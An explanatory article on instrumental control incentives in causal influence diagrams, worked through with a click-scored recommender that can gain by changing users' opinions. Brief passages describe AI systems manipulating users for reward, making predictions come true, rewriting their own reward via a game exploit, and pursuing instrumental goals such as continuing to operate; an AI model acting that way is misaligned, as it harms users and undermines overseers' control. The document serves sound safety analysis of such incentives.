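# Instrumental control incentives and the manipulation of users

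## Agents, objectives and causal diagrams

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence some part of the world as a means of raising the score it is trying to maximise. An agent is anything whose choices serve an objective, such as a person, a company or a trained program. The usual example is a recommender system, the software that picks the posts in a social media feed. If its operator scores it on clicks, it can raise the score by working out what a user already cares about and showing matching posts. It can also raise the score by showing posts that change the user's opinions, if the change leads the user to click more. Clicks count the same in both cases, but many people who would welcome posts that match their interests would object to having their opinions changed.

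Clicks stand in for something harder to measure, such as whether users found the feed worth their time. As Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, designers can rarely define success with perfect accuracy for open-ended tasks, so the objective they settle for often rewards behaviour they did not want. Research on incentives tries to identify such behaviour from the objective and its surroundings, ideally before the system is trained.

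### Predicting behaviour from an objective

The method is to assume a policy (a rule for choosing) that is good at maximising the objective, and ask what that policy would do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with chess. A chess player often has an incentive to take the opponent's queen, whether the player is a grandmaster or a program, and however either works internally. The prediction assumes only that the player is "smart enough" to do what helps it win.

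Inferring an agent's incentives also requires facts about the environment. A pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, but as Carey and colleagues point out, a safe altitude for a helicopter is not the same as for an aeroplane. For the recommender, we need to know whether posts change opinions and whether opinions change clicks. If either link is missing, the recommender can't gain clicks by changing opinions. A log of who clicked on what is not enough to show whether these links exist. If heated posts and heated users appear together, the posts may have heated the users, or the system may have sent those posts to users who were already heated. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2019 that nobody can infer incentives without some causal assumptions.

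The prediction can fail. In a later post on the same framework, Everitt, Fox and colleagues treat incentives as only one influence on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment. A recommender might have a strong incentive to change users' opinions but never do so, because its training never found the posts that would work. The method should therefore suit strong optimisers better than weak ones. Its advantage is that one analysis applies to every model a training regime might produce, without testing each model separately.

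### The recommender as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what the agent chooses, what it maximises, and how causes run between the two. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node, usually a square or rectangle, marks the agent's choice.
- A utility node, a diamond or an octagon, marks what the agent maximises. If there are several, the agent maximises their sum.
- Every other variable gets an ordinary node, a circle or a rounded box, which the literature calls a chance node or a structure node.

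An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Arrows into a decision node more specifically show what the agent knows when it chooses, and they are often dotted.

The recommender's diagram needs five nodes. A user arrives with *original opinions*. The platform has a *model* of those opinions, perhaps built from past clicks, so an arrow runs from the original opinions to the model. The decision node is which *posts to show*, and a dotted arrow runs to it from the model. The user's *influenced opinions* depend on both the original opinions and the posts, so an arrow runs to them from each. The utility node is *clicks*. One arrow runs to it from the posts, since people can only click on posts they are shown, and another from the influenced opinions, since people click on what appeals to them by then.

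The missing arrows also represent assumptions. No arrow runs straight from the original opinions to the posts, because the system cannot observe those opinions directly and can only use its model. There is also no arrow from the posts back to the original opinions, because a post cannot change what someone thought before seeing it. Opinions appear twice because the graph cannot contain loops, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

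The simplest example in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, is a one-step Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has a first state, an action, a second state and a reward. The recommender's diagram has almost the same structure, with the user's opinions as the state. It differs in that the system sees only a model of the first state, and its action affects the reward directly as well as through the second state.

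A real feed involves thousands of choices, but the diagram shows only one. Everitt and colleagues describe a way to combine many decisions into one by treating the choice of the whole policy as the decision. The diagram then can't show which posts the incentive applies to, but that seems tolerable when the question is whether the system has any incentive to influence the user at all.

### Policies, interventions and the full model

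The diagram contains no quantities. A structural causal influence model adds them. It consists of

1. the diagram,
2. a hidden random variable for each node,
3. a function for each node except the decision, and
4. a probability distribution over the hidden variables, which must be independent of one another.

Each function computes its node's value from the node's hidden variable and the values of the nodes with arrows into it. All the randomness in the system therefore comes from the hidden variables. Once they and the decision have values, the functions determine the values of all the other nodes.

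Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the users start with mild opinions and half with strong ones, and that the platform's model correctly identifies which each user has. The system can show calm posts or heated posts. Calm posts don't change opinions. Heated posts turn mild opinions into strong ones half the time, depending on a hidden variable, how suggestible the user is that day. A user who ends up with mild opinions clicks 4 times on calm posts and once on heated ones. A user who ends up with strong opinions clicks twice on calm posts and 8 times on heated ones.

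The decision node has no function yet, and a policy supplies it. Formally, a policy is a function from what the agent observes to a decision, with a private random number as an extra input in case the agent wants to randomise. With a policy in place nothing remains to choose, and the model turns into an ordinary structural causal model from which anyone can compute the expected clicks. An optimal policy is one whose expected utility no other policy beats. Leaving randomising aside, the recommender has four policies:

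| Policy | Clicks from a user who starts mild | Clicks from a user who starts strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Match posts to opinions | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Heated posts for everyone | 4.5 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Heated for mild users, calm for strong | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 |

The optimal policy is to show everyone heated posts. A mild user who sees them clicks 8 times if they take effect and once if they don't, for an average of 4.5, compared with 4 clicks for calm posts. If heated posts took effect on fewer than three in seven mild users, matching posts to users would be optimal instead. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the diagram alone doesn't determine which policy is optimal.

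An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(*X* = *x*) means replacing the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaving every other function unchanged. This may change variables downstream of *X* but not those upstream. For example, do(influenced opinions = mild) makes every user's resulting opinions mild, whatever the feed contained. Heated posts then earn 1 click from every user and calm posts earn 4. The previously optimal policy drops from 6.25 clicks to 1, so there is no longer a reason to show heated posts.

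Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Under the matching policy, if we observe that a user got heated posts, we can infer that the user started with a strong opinion. If we instead force heated posts on a user picked at random, the probability that the user started with a strong opinion stays at one in two. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different function instead of a constant. For example, it could make heated posts have no effect on anyone, so that all users kept the opinions they came with.

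### From decision analysis to the 2021 paper

Most of these tools predate the worry about recommenders. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out influence diagrams in 1984 as a tool for decision analysis. Howard had asked in 1966 how much a decision maker gains by learning something before choosing, and later writers asked how much one would gain by controlling something. Judea Pearl's structural causal models supplied the functions, the hidden variables and the interventions. Carey and colleagues credit Philip Dawid's functional influence diagrams of 2002, and a form that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter used in 1995, as forerunners of combining influence diagrams with structural causal models.

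The reason for applying these tools to AI came from arguments about instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to share instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Examples include acquiring resources and continuing to operate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to social media. In a 2019 discussion that Carey and colleagues quote, he said that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get reward, that the state of the world here is the user's brain, and that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Being able to predict a user helps a system choose what to send. Russell was reasoning from the system's objective, so his remark is not evidence that any feed had done this. His argument also does not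 require users to become angrier or more extreme, since any change that makes their next click easier to predict would be enough. Carey and colleagues suggest that more emotional users may be easier to predict, which would connect the two kinds of change.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal version in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they defined an intervention incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable if being able to intervene on it, softly or otherwise, would increase the expected utility the agent can get. The paper also gives a test for the incentive that uses only the graph. Its main safety example is a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail because of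 the prediction. The system would then be rewarded for a correct answer, so it can gain from making its answers come true.

This definition is too broad to help much in predicting what a policy will do. Carey and colleagues objected with the case of a chess program. It would win at once if its opponent resigned, so under this definition it has an intervention incentive on resignation even when none of its moves could cause one. Similarly, the recommender has an intervention incentive on users' original opinions, which it cannot change. It would average 8 clicks instead of 6.25 if every user were strong from the start.

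Everitt and colleagues recognised this point in 2019 and partly answered it. They wrote that if the diagram is literally true, the agent cannot influence a variable that its decision does not reach. But a diagram is usually an approximation, and an agent may find a route that the designers left out. Players of Super Mario have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use such a trick to rewrite its own reward. A list of everything an agent would gain from controlling is therefore useful when the diagram might be incomplete, but it does not show which variables the agent's decision will affect.

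To address that second question, Carey and colleagues introduced the "control incentive" in 2020, along with the structural causal influence model. An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its utility. The exact definition compares the utility the agent gets with the utility it would have got had only that variable responded to a different decision, so applying it requires the functions and hidden variables as well as the graph. Carey and colleagues also applied the concept to the content-selecting algorithm, with the user's opinions as the variable.

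*Agent Incentives* (2021) replaced the term "control incentive" with "instrumental control incentive", to stress that the control is a means to utility. It kept the 2019 concept under an older name from decision analysis, "value of control". Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg published the paper at AAAI, a large general AI conference. All but Carey, who was at Oxford, had a DeepMind affiliation. For the click-scored recommender, the original and influenced opinions both have value of control, but only the influenced opinions have an instrumental control incentive.

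## The definition, with a worked example

An agent has a reason to steer a variable only if controlling it would be useful and the agent's decision can affect it. Carey and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online changes how many students attend, and attendance changes the results, so attendance meets both conditions. The lecturer would also like to control whether students fall ill, but the decision doesn't affect that. The reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper meet neither condition.

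Value of control captures only the first condition, that controlling the variable would be useful. Adding a separate check for the second, that the decision can affect the variable, is still not enough. Suppose test results improve only if every student attends, and the lecturer's choice can move attendance between 60% and 80%. Controlling attendance would be useful, and the choice does affect attendance, but no change the lecturer can cause affects the results. The definition therefore has to link the two conditions by evaluating how a change that the decision can make to the variable affects utility.

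### A click example

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a platform shows each user one post, which is either political or apolitical. The user's opinion is either calm or agitated. A political post always agitates the user, and an apolitical one always leaves the user calm. Expected clicks depend on both the post and the opinion:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.50 | 0.60 |
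| Political post | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The platform can only bring about two of these four cases. It gets 0.50 clicks from an apolitical post, which leaves the user calm, and 0.80 from a political post, which doesn't, so the optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. The other two figures are for users who saw one post but have the opinion that the other post would have produced.

One of those figures shows how much the platform relies on agitation. If the user had somehow stayed calm, the political post would have earned 0.40 clicks instead of 0.80. This is a nested counterfactual, written $U_{X_d}$, where *X* is the variable in question and *d* is some alternative decision. It takes four steps to work out:

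1. Fix all the hidden variables, which amounts to picking one particular user on one particular day.
2. Make decision *d* and note the value that *X* takes. This value is $X_d$.
3. Start again with the same hidden variables and let the policy make its usual decision, but set *X* to the value from step 2.
4. The utility that results is $U_{X_d}$.

Here *X* is the user's opinion and *d* is the apolitical post. Step 2 gives a calm user, and step 3 shows that user a political post, for an expected 0.40 clicks. The counterfactual is "nested" because, as *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) explains, the value we write into the second run is the result of an intervention in a different copy of the model. Both runs must use the same hidden variables because users may differ. Someone who is hard to agitate may also rarely click.

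### The 2021 definition

*Agent Incentives* gives the definition for a structural causal influence model with one decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* in a decision context *c* if the following inequality holds for all optimal policies $\pi$:

$$E_{\pi}[U_{X_d} \mid c] \neq E_{\pi}[U \mid c].$$

The right-hand side is an optimal policy's expected utility in that context, summed over all the utility nodes. The left-hand side is the same policy's expected utility if *X* alone had responded as though the decision were *d*. In the click example, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.80, so the platform has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

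A decision context is a particular set of values for everything the agent observes before choosing. The platform in this example observes nothing, so it has only one context. The recommender in the previous section knew whether each user started with mild or strong opinions, so it had two. Its optimal policy was to show everyone heated posts, which earned an average of 4.5 clicks from a user who started mild. If that user's opinions had responded as though the posts were calm, they would have stayed mild and the heated posts would have earned 1 click, so there is an incentive on the user's resulting opinions in that context. A user who starts strong stays strong whatever the feed contains, so the same substitution leaves the 8 clicks unchanged and there is no incentive.

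Since the formula compares averages within a context, gains and losses can cancel. Suppose the table above is right for half the users, but for the other half a political post earns 0.80 clicks if they are calm and 0.40 if they are agitated. If the platform can't tell the two halves apart, political posts earn an average of 0.60 whether or not they agitate anyone, and there is no incentive on opinion. If the platform learns to tell them apart, the first half becomes a context of its own, with the same incentive as before. Giving a system more information about its users can therefore create an incentive.

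The phrase "all optimal policies" matters when policies tie. Suppose the original example had a third post, a gardening video that leaves the user calm and earns 0.80 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Showing everyone political posts and showing everyone the gardening video would then both be optimal. Under the gardening policy, changing the user's opinion makes no difference to clicks, so one optimal policy makes no use of opinion and there is no incentive on opinion. If the video earned only 0.79 clicks, the political policy would be the only optimal one and the incentive would return.

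Under this demanding definition, an incentive is something that optimal performance requires, not just allows. In the tied case, a platform could easily end up with the political policy, which earns its 0.80 clicks only by agitating people, and there would still be no incentive under the definition.

The formula also uses "differs from" where one might expect "is less than". In the click example, the substitution lowers utility, as it should if agitating the user is a means to clicks. Carey describes the substitution as decreasing performance when comparing the definition with the concept of intent. But the formula also counts cases where the optimal policy's influence on *X* lowers its utility, and a later section works through one. *Agent Incentives* gives an informal reading that fits the formula better. In this reading, the agent could choose its influence on *X* separately from its decision's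 other effects, and there is an incentive if that choice would matter.

### Which alternative decision?

The 2021 formula contains *d*, but the definition doesn't specify which decision *d* is. It can't require a difference for every *d*, because then no agent would ever have an incentive. There is always at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and setting *d* to the decision that policy already makes changes nothing. For example, if a policy always shows political posts, setting *d* to the political post gives the same agitated user and the same 0.80 clicks.

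The 2020 version, by Carey and colleagues, doesn't have this gap. Under it, there is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, the two expectations differ for some decision context with non-zero probability and some alternative decision *d*. The proofs in *Agent Incentives* fit this reading. To show that an incentive is possible whenever the decision can affect utility through *X*, the proof constructs a model in which every variable along the route is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting *d* to 0 makes *X* equal 0 and lowers utility to 0, and that single alternative is enough to establish the incentive. The proof that no incentive is possible without such a route covers every *d*, since any *d* that made a difference would be enough for an incentive.

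This still leaves open whether *d* may vary from one optimal policy to another. Raising the clicks on an apolitical post from a calm user to 0.80 in the original table makes both posts optimal, but no single *d* works for both policies. If the policy is to show political posts, the alternative that makes a difference is the apolitical post, which would leave the user calm and cut clicks from 0.80 to 0.40. If the policy is to show apolitical posts, it is the political post, which would agitate the user and cut clicks from 0.80 to 0.60.

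Under the 2020 version, *d* can depend on the policy, so there is an incentive on opinion. There is none if we read the 2021 formula as requiring the same *d* throughout. The 2020 reading seems better, since the platform's clicks depend on the user's opinion whichever optimal policy it follows. The example also shows that an incentive on opinion isn't necessarily an incentive to agitate people, since one of the two optimal policies depends on keeping them calm.

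The two versions also treat the decision context differently. The 2020 version allows the context to vary with the policy, while the 2021 version fixes the context first. This difference doesn't matter, because with only one decision an agent can choose its behaviour in each context separately. If every context had an optimal behaviour that didn't use *X*, we could combine those behaviours into an optimal policy that never used *X*, and there would be no incentive under either version.

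Carey extended the definition in 2024 from single variables to sets of variables, still without specifying *d*. Sets are useful when one influence can stand in for another. Suppose that a political post agitates both the user and the user's friends, and that either kind of agitation is enough to get 0.80 clicks. Calming only the user or only the friends leaves clicks at 0.80, so there is no incentive on either variable alone. Calming everyone cuts clicks to 0.40, so there is an incentive on the pair. An analyst who checked one variable at a time with the 2021 definition would miss it.

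Researchers also use the 2021 definition to compare training methods. The MONA method trains an agent to optimise one step at a time while an overseer judges the longer-term merits of each step. The paper that proposes it, *MONA* (2025), proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none on states and rewards beyond the current step.

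### The direct effect and the effect through opinion

In the original example, political posts earn 0.30 more clicks than apolitical ones. We can split this difference into the post's direct effect and its effect through the user's opinion by changing the post first and the opinion second. A political post earns 0.40 clicks from a user who stays calm, 0.10 fewer than an apolitical post would, so the direct effect is −0.10. Letting the user become agitated then adds 0.40 clicks, which is the effect through opinion. Political posts therefore earn more clicks overall only because they agitate users.

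*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) showed how to define effects of this kind without assuming that they add up along each route. Direct effects were easier to define, because an experimenter can hold every intermediate variable constant and see what still changes. That method fails for indirect effects, since there is no variable to hold constant that would block only the direct route.

In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may also affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it. Any change in recovery must come from the aspirin. He calls this the natural indirect effect because the dose is what each patient would naturally take on the drug, rather than one the experimenter picked. For the natural direct effect,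 each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

These effects depend on which option we treat as the starting point. If we follow Pearl's recipe with the apolitical post in the role of "no drug", we show the user an apolitical post but supply the agitation that a political post would have caused. Clicks rise from 0.50 to 0.60, so the natural indirect effect is +0.10 and not +0.40. There are two ways to split the same total:

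| Order of changes | Direct effect | Effect through opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post first, then opinion | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Opinion first, then post | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

The two rows differ because agitation adds 0.10 clicks to an apolitical post but 0.40 to a political one. The difference of 0.30 arises only when the post and the opinion change together. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by VanderWeele that treats this difference as a separate component, called the mediated interaction.

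Statisticians call both figures the "natural indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the smaller one (0.10 here) the "pure" effect and the larger one (0.40) the "total" effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses "natural indirect effect" for the larger figure, because only that one and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect. In our example, the natural direct effect is −0.10, so adding 0.40 gives the total effect of 0.30, whereas adding 0.10 gives zero.

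The definition of an instrumental control incentive takes the optimal policy as its starting point. Carey and colleagues state that there is a control incentive when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision in some context has a non-zero average natural indirect effect on utility through *X*. In the example, switching from the optimal policy to the apolitical post has a natural indirect effect of 0.40 − 0.80, or −0.40. The starting point can determine whether there is any effect. If agitated users clicked on apolitical posts at the same 0.50 rate as calm ones, the effect measured from the apolitical post would be zero. Measured from the optimal policy, it would still be −0.40, and the incentive would remain.

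### What the definition leaves out

The definition covers only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. If a political post got 0.79 clicks from a calm user instead of 0.40, agitating the user would gain the platform only 0.01 clicks, but the incentive would still count as present. The difference between the two sides of the formula is a natural measure of strength. We can read it off the table in an invented example, but in practice someone would have to measure it.

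That is difficult because no user in the example ever sees a political post and stays calm. Pearl, following a 1992 argument by James Robins and Sander Greenland, explains that measuring natural effects would generally require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Comparing two separate groups isn't enough, even if the experimenter randomises them well. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) describes the problem in terms of "cross-world" quantities, which combine outcomes from two situations that can't both happen to the same person.

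Extra assumptions can help. In the previous section's example, heated posts left half of the mild users mild. A platform could count the clicks of the users who stayed mild and assume that the others would have clicked just as often if they had stayed mild. This assumption works if the hidden variables are independent, as they are by definition in a structural causal influence model, but fails if the users who are hardest to agitate are also less inclined to click. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of incentives from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

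The definition also concerns optimal policies in a model, not any particular trained system. As the previous section noted, training may miss an influence that the optimal policy relies on. It may also settle on one that the optimal policy doesn't need. Suppose the gardening video earns 0.81 clicks. Showing it to everyone is now the only optimal policy, so there is no incentive on opinion. A recommender that had settled on political posts would earn just 0.01 fewer clicks than the optimum, and it would agitate every user.

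The formula applies to both good and bad influence. Suppose a tutoring program chooses between a routine exercise and a puzzle that makes students curious, and its score is the number of problems they finish. With the same four numbers as in the click example, the program has an incentive on students' curiosity, which most teachers would welcome. The lecturer's incentive on attendance is also harmless.

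The platform has an instrumental control incentive on clicks as well as on opinion, because there would have been 0.50 clicks instead of 0.80 if clicks had responded as though the post were apolitical. The formula treats clicks and opinion alike, so any objection to one incentive and not the other has to come from the designers.

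## Reading the incentive off a diagram

Checking the definition directly requires numbers, such as how often a post changes someone's mind and how many clicks follow. Designers seldom have these before they build a system, but they may already know what affects what. *Agent Incentives* proves a criterion that uses only the arrows. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

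A diagram "admits" the incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it in at least one decision context. Only a model, with its functions and probabilities, can have an incentive. A diagram covers every model that shares its arrows, and some of them may have the incentive while others don't. In 2020, Carey and colleagues used "compatible with" for the same relation.

We can apply the test by hand in two passes. Start at the decision and mark every node that we can reach by following arrows forwards. Then start at the utility node and mark every node that we can reach by following arrows backwards. The nodes with both marks are the ones on a path. For the click-scored recommender, the passes give:

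| Node | Can posts affect it? | Can it affect clicks? | Does the diagram admit the incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Model of the opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | It is the utility node | Yes |

The user's original opinions affect clicks both through the user's influenced opinions and through the model that determines which posts the user gets. But no arrows lead from the posts back to the original opinions, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. There is one on clicks, because the path from the posts through influenced opinions ends at clicks, and the criterion includes the variable at the end of the path.

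The table leaves out the posts themselves. Read literally, the theorem covers them too, because the posts are the decision and a path that starts at the decision passes through it. But *Agent Incentives* lists only clicks and influenced opinions for the recommender, and Carey assumes in his 2024 proof that the variables under test aren't decisions. The omission makes little difference, since any agent whose decision matters has a use for controlling it.

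### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

If no path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node, then either the decision doesn't lead to *X*, or *X* doesn't lead to any utility node. If both links existed, we could join them into a path through *X*.

The nested counterfactual takes the value *X* would have had under some other decision *d* and puts it into a run where the policy makes its usual decision. We need to show that this substitution never changes utility.

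If the decision doesn't lead to *X*, then with all the hidden variables fixed, *X* takes the same value under *d* as under the usual decision. The value of *X* depends only on its own hidden variable and its direct causes. None of those causes can be downstream of the decision, because then *X* would be too, and the same is true of their causes, all the way back. Every function on the way to *X* therefore gets the same inputs under both decisions, so the substitution changes nothing. For example, nothing the feed shows can change the opinions a user arrived with.

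Suppose *X* doesn't lead to utility. For example, posts might affect how users describe the platform to their friends, but those descriptions don't affect the clicks the platform counts. A different post might have produced a different description, but substituting that description wouldn't change clicks.

In both cases utility is the same for every setting of the hidden variables, so its average in each decision context is also the same. The two sides of the definition's formula are therefore equal, and there is no incentive.

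This argument holds for any policy, optimal or not, and any alternative decision, so it also applies to a badly trained recommender. Such a system might still change *X*, but none of its clicks would depend on the change. Incentive analysis is generally more reliable for strong optimisers than for weak ones, but this half of the test is equally reliable for both.

### Why a path makes the incentive possible

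For the other direction, suppose a path does run through *X*. We need to find only one model with the incentive, and we can choose its functions. The proof in *Agent Incentives* uses the model from the previous section, in which each node on the path copies the one before it. The proof sets every other variable to zero.

In the recommender's diagram, influenced opinions copy the posts (1 for heated, 0 for calm), and clicks copy the influenced opinions. Original opinions and the platform's model of them are always 0. Heated posts are optimal, but they would get no clicks if opinions had responded as though the posts were calm. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions in this example.

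Some of the diagram's arrows have no effect in the model. Clicks depend on opinions but not directly on posts, and a user's final opinions don't depend on their initial ones. This is formally allowed because an arrow only makes one variable an input to another's function, and a function's output need not depend on every input.

The copying model shows that no test based on arrows alone could correctly rule out more incentives than the path test does. A test that ruled out more would have to declare the incentive impossible in some diagram with a path, and the copying model would be a counterexample. The model doesn't need to describe real users realistically to show this.

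Carey extends the result to sets of variables. A diagram admits an incentive on a set if a path passes through at least one member. In the previous section's example, agitating either a user or the user's friends was enough to earn the extra clicks, so under the definition there was an incentive only on the pair. The path test flags both variables individually, so an analyst doesn't have to think of the right pair. If the test clears every variable in a group, it also clears the group.

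*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that, under one definition of intention, the same path also determines whether a diagram allows an agent to influence a variable intentionally.

### A path without an incentive

A missing path therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive in every model with that diagram, but a model with a path may or may not have one. Suppose a platform shows each user either football posts or cooking posts. The diagram has a single node for the user's state, which includes their topic of interest and their mood. Each kind of post makes users interested in its topic but doesn't affect their mood. Cheerful users click 6 times and gloomy users click 3 times, whatever their topic of interest. Football posts get one extra click from every user because they have better pictures.

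The optimal policy is to show everyone football posts, which earns 7 clicks from a cheerful user and 4 from a gloomy one. The diagram has a path from posts to the user's state to clicks, but posts don't affect mood, which is the only part of the state that clicks depend on. If the user's state had responded as though the posts were about cooking, the user would have been interested in cooking but in the same mood. Clicks would still be 7 or 4, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the user's state.

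Splitting the node into topic and mood lets us get a definite answer from the arrows. In the new diagram, posts have arrows to topic and clicks, and mood has an arrow to clicks. There is no arrow from posts to mood or from topic to clicks. Neither topic nor mood is therefore on a path from posts to clicks, so the test rules out an incentive on either. When the test flags something as broad as "preferences", it helps to ask which preferences the posts change and which ones affect clicks.

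Redrawing the diagram doesn't always help. In an earlier example, agitation raised clicks for half the users and lowered them by the same amount for the other half. The platform couldn't tell the two halves apart, so it had no incentive to influence opinion, even though every arrow on the path represented a real effect.

Carey left open in 2024 how often a model has an incentive that its diagram admits, but he suggested a way to approach the question. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that, roughly, when a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent for almost every choice of probabilities. Something similar might hold for incentives. In the example with political and apolitical posts, ties aside, the incentive disappears only if the optimal post gets exactly the same number of clicks from calm and agitated users. If we drew the click rates at random from a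 continuous range, they would almost never match exactly.

A general theorem of this kind would have limited practical value, though. Real click rates aren't random draws, and even a tiny difference counts as an incentive. The arrows don't show whether the difference is big enough for training to find and exploit, which is what designers mostly need to know.

### Getting the arrows right

The test can rule out an incentive only if the missing arrows are also missing in reality. This is hard to check, even by experiment. Suppose the platform with political and apolitical posts shows each kind to a random group of users. It will record 0.50 clicks from calm users who saw apolitical posts, and 0.80 from agitated users who saw political ones.

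One analyst might conclude that agitation causes some of the extra clicks and draw an arrow from opinion to clicks, while another might conclude that political posts are just more clickable and leave the arrow out. Both diagrams fit everything the platform can observe by changing its posts, but only the one with the arrow admits an incentive on opinion. *Agent Incentives* makes the same point with two diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy. To tell the analysts' diagrams apart, someone would have to change users' opinions by some means other than the platform's posts, such as calming people who have just seen a political post.

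*Agent Incentives* adds that many causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. For example, a designer can read the platform's code and see that it computes the score only from clicks. But the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks depend on how people respond, so the designer can't check them by reading the code.

According to Carey, the test is most useful when experts know what affects what but not by how much. If they know less, they can't draw the diagram. If they have abundant experimental data, they may be able to measure the behaviour they care about directly, without a diagram. Some situations also don't fit any fixed diagram. For example, notifications stop affecting the mood of users who turn them off, but the diagram has to keep the arrow from notifications to mood for everyone else. The test will therefore still flag a path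 that no longer exists for these users. Carey suggests developing similar tests for probability trees and game trees, which can represent different causal links on different branches.

### Choosing what to draw

A diagram can mislead even if every arrow is correct, because whoever draws it may leave out a variable that matters. If the recommender's diagram had no node for opinions, the direct arrow from posts to clicks would include their influence. The test would flag clicks but could not show whether the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions.

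Including the variable may not be enough either. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose posts affect which news channels a user follows, and the channels affect both the user's opinions and the user's clicks, but opinions don't affect clicks. Under the test, the platform has an incentive to influence the choice of channels but no incentive to influence opinions. Yet steering users towards the channels that earn the most clicks might change their opinions as much as if the platform had an incentive to change them.

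The analyst must also decide what counts as the agent and what counts as its utility. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which this choice alone determines the result. The example uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward to expect from each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. A Q-learner choosing between political and apolitical posts would eventually estimate 0.80 clicks for political posts and 0.50 for apolitical ones, so it would show everyone political posts.

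In the natural diagram, the agent is the whole system, and it maximises clicks. There is a path from posts through opinion to clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive on opinion. Alternatively, we could treat the agent as just the part of the program that looks up the estimates and picks the post with the highest one. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the observed state and the chosen post. Opinion still affects clicks, but clicks are no longer a utility node, so there is no path from posts through opinion to utility and the diagram admits no incentive on opinion.

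The program still shows the same posts to the same users and agitates them just as much. Carey points out that the influence may still be finely tuned to the objective, even though the narrower diagram classifies it as a side effect. The wider diagram seems better for predicting what happens to users. The estimate for political posts is 0.80 only because agitated users click more, and the narrower diagram leaves that out.

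Ideally, there would be a rule for deciding what to treat as a decision. Carey mentions an approach, published by Kenton and colleagues in 2023, that looks at how the causal mechanisms themselves depend on one another. He adds that its results still depend on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary physical variables.

### More than one decision

A real feed makes many decisions, and the test covers only one. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways around this.

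One method, from the first section, treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision. Suppose a platform chooses posts on Monday and again on Tuesday, after observing how the user reacted. We turn both choices into ordinary nodes and add a new decision node with an arrow to each. The new node's value is a complete rule for what to show on Monday and what to show on Tuesday after each possible reaction. If Monday's posts affect the user's opinion on Monday night, and that opinion affects Tuesday's clicks, a path runs from the policy through the opinion to the clicks. The diagram then admits an incentive on Monday night's opinion for the choice of policy, but not for Monday's or Tuesday's choice specifically.

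The other way is to examine one choice at a time while holding the rules for the others fixed. This identifies which choice has the incentive, but the answer can depend on the rules we fix. Suppose Monday's posts can make users curious about a political scandal. That curiosity will lead to clicks if Tuesday's rule is to show stories about the scandal, but it may lead to none if the rule is to show everyone the weather forecast.

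Carey builds a definition around this dependence and illustrates it with a combination lock that opens on 9-9. One decision sets the first digit and another sets the second. Utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the first digit is 9, the second must also be 9 to open the lock, so there is an incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive on it.

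Carey therefore distinguishes four kinds of incentive, according to how the agent makes its other decisions. In his names for them, "A" stands for all policies and "E" for the existence of at least one:

| Name | Condition | Does it hold for the second digit? |
|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | The incentive is present under every policy for the other decisions | No, it is absent if the first digit is 8 |
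| A-optimal | It is present under every optimal policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | It is present under at least one optimal policy | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | It is present under at least one policy, good or bad | Yes |

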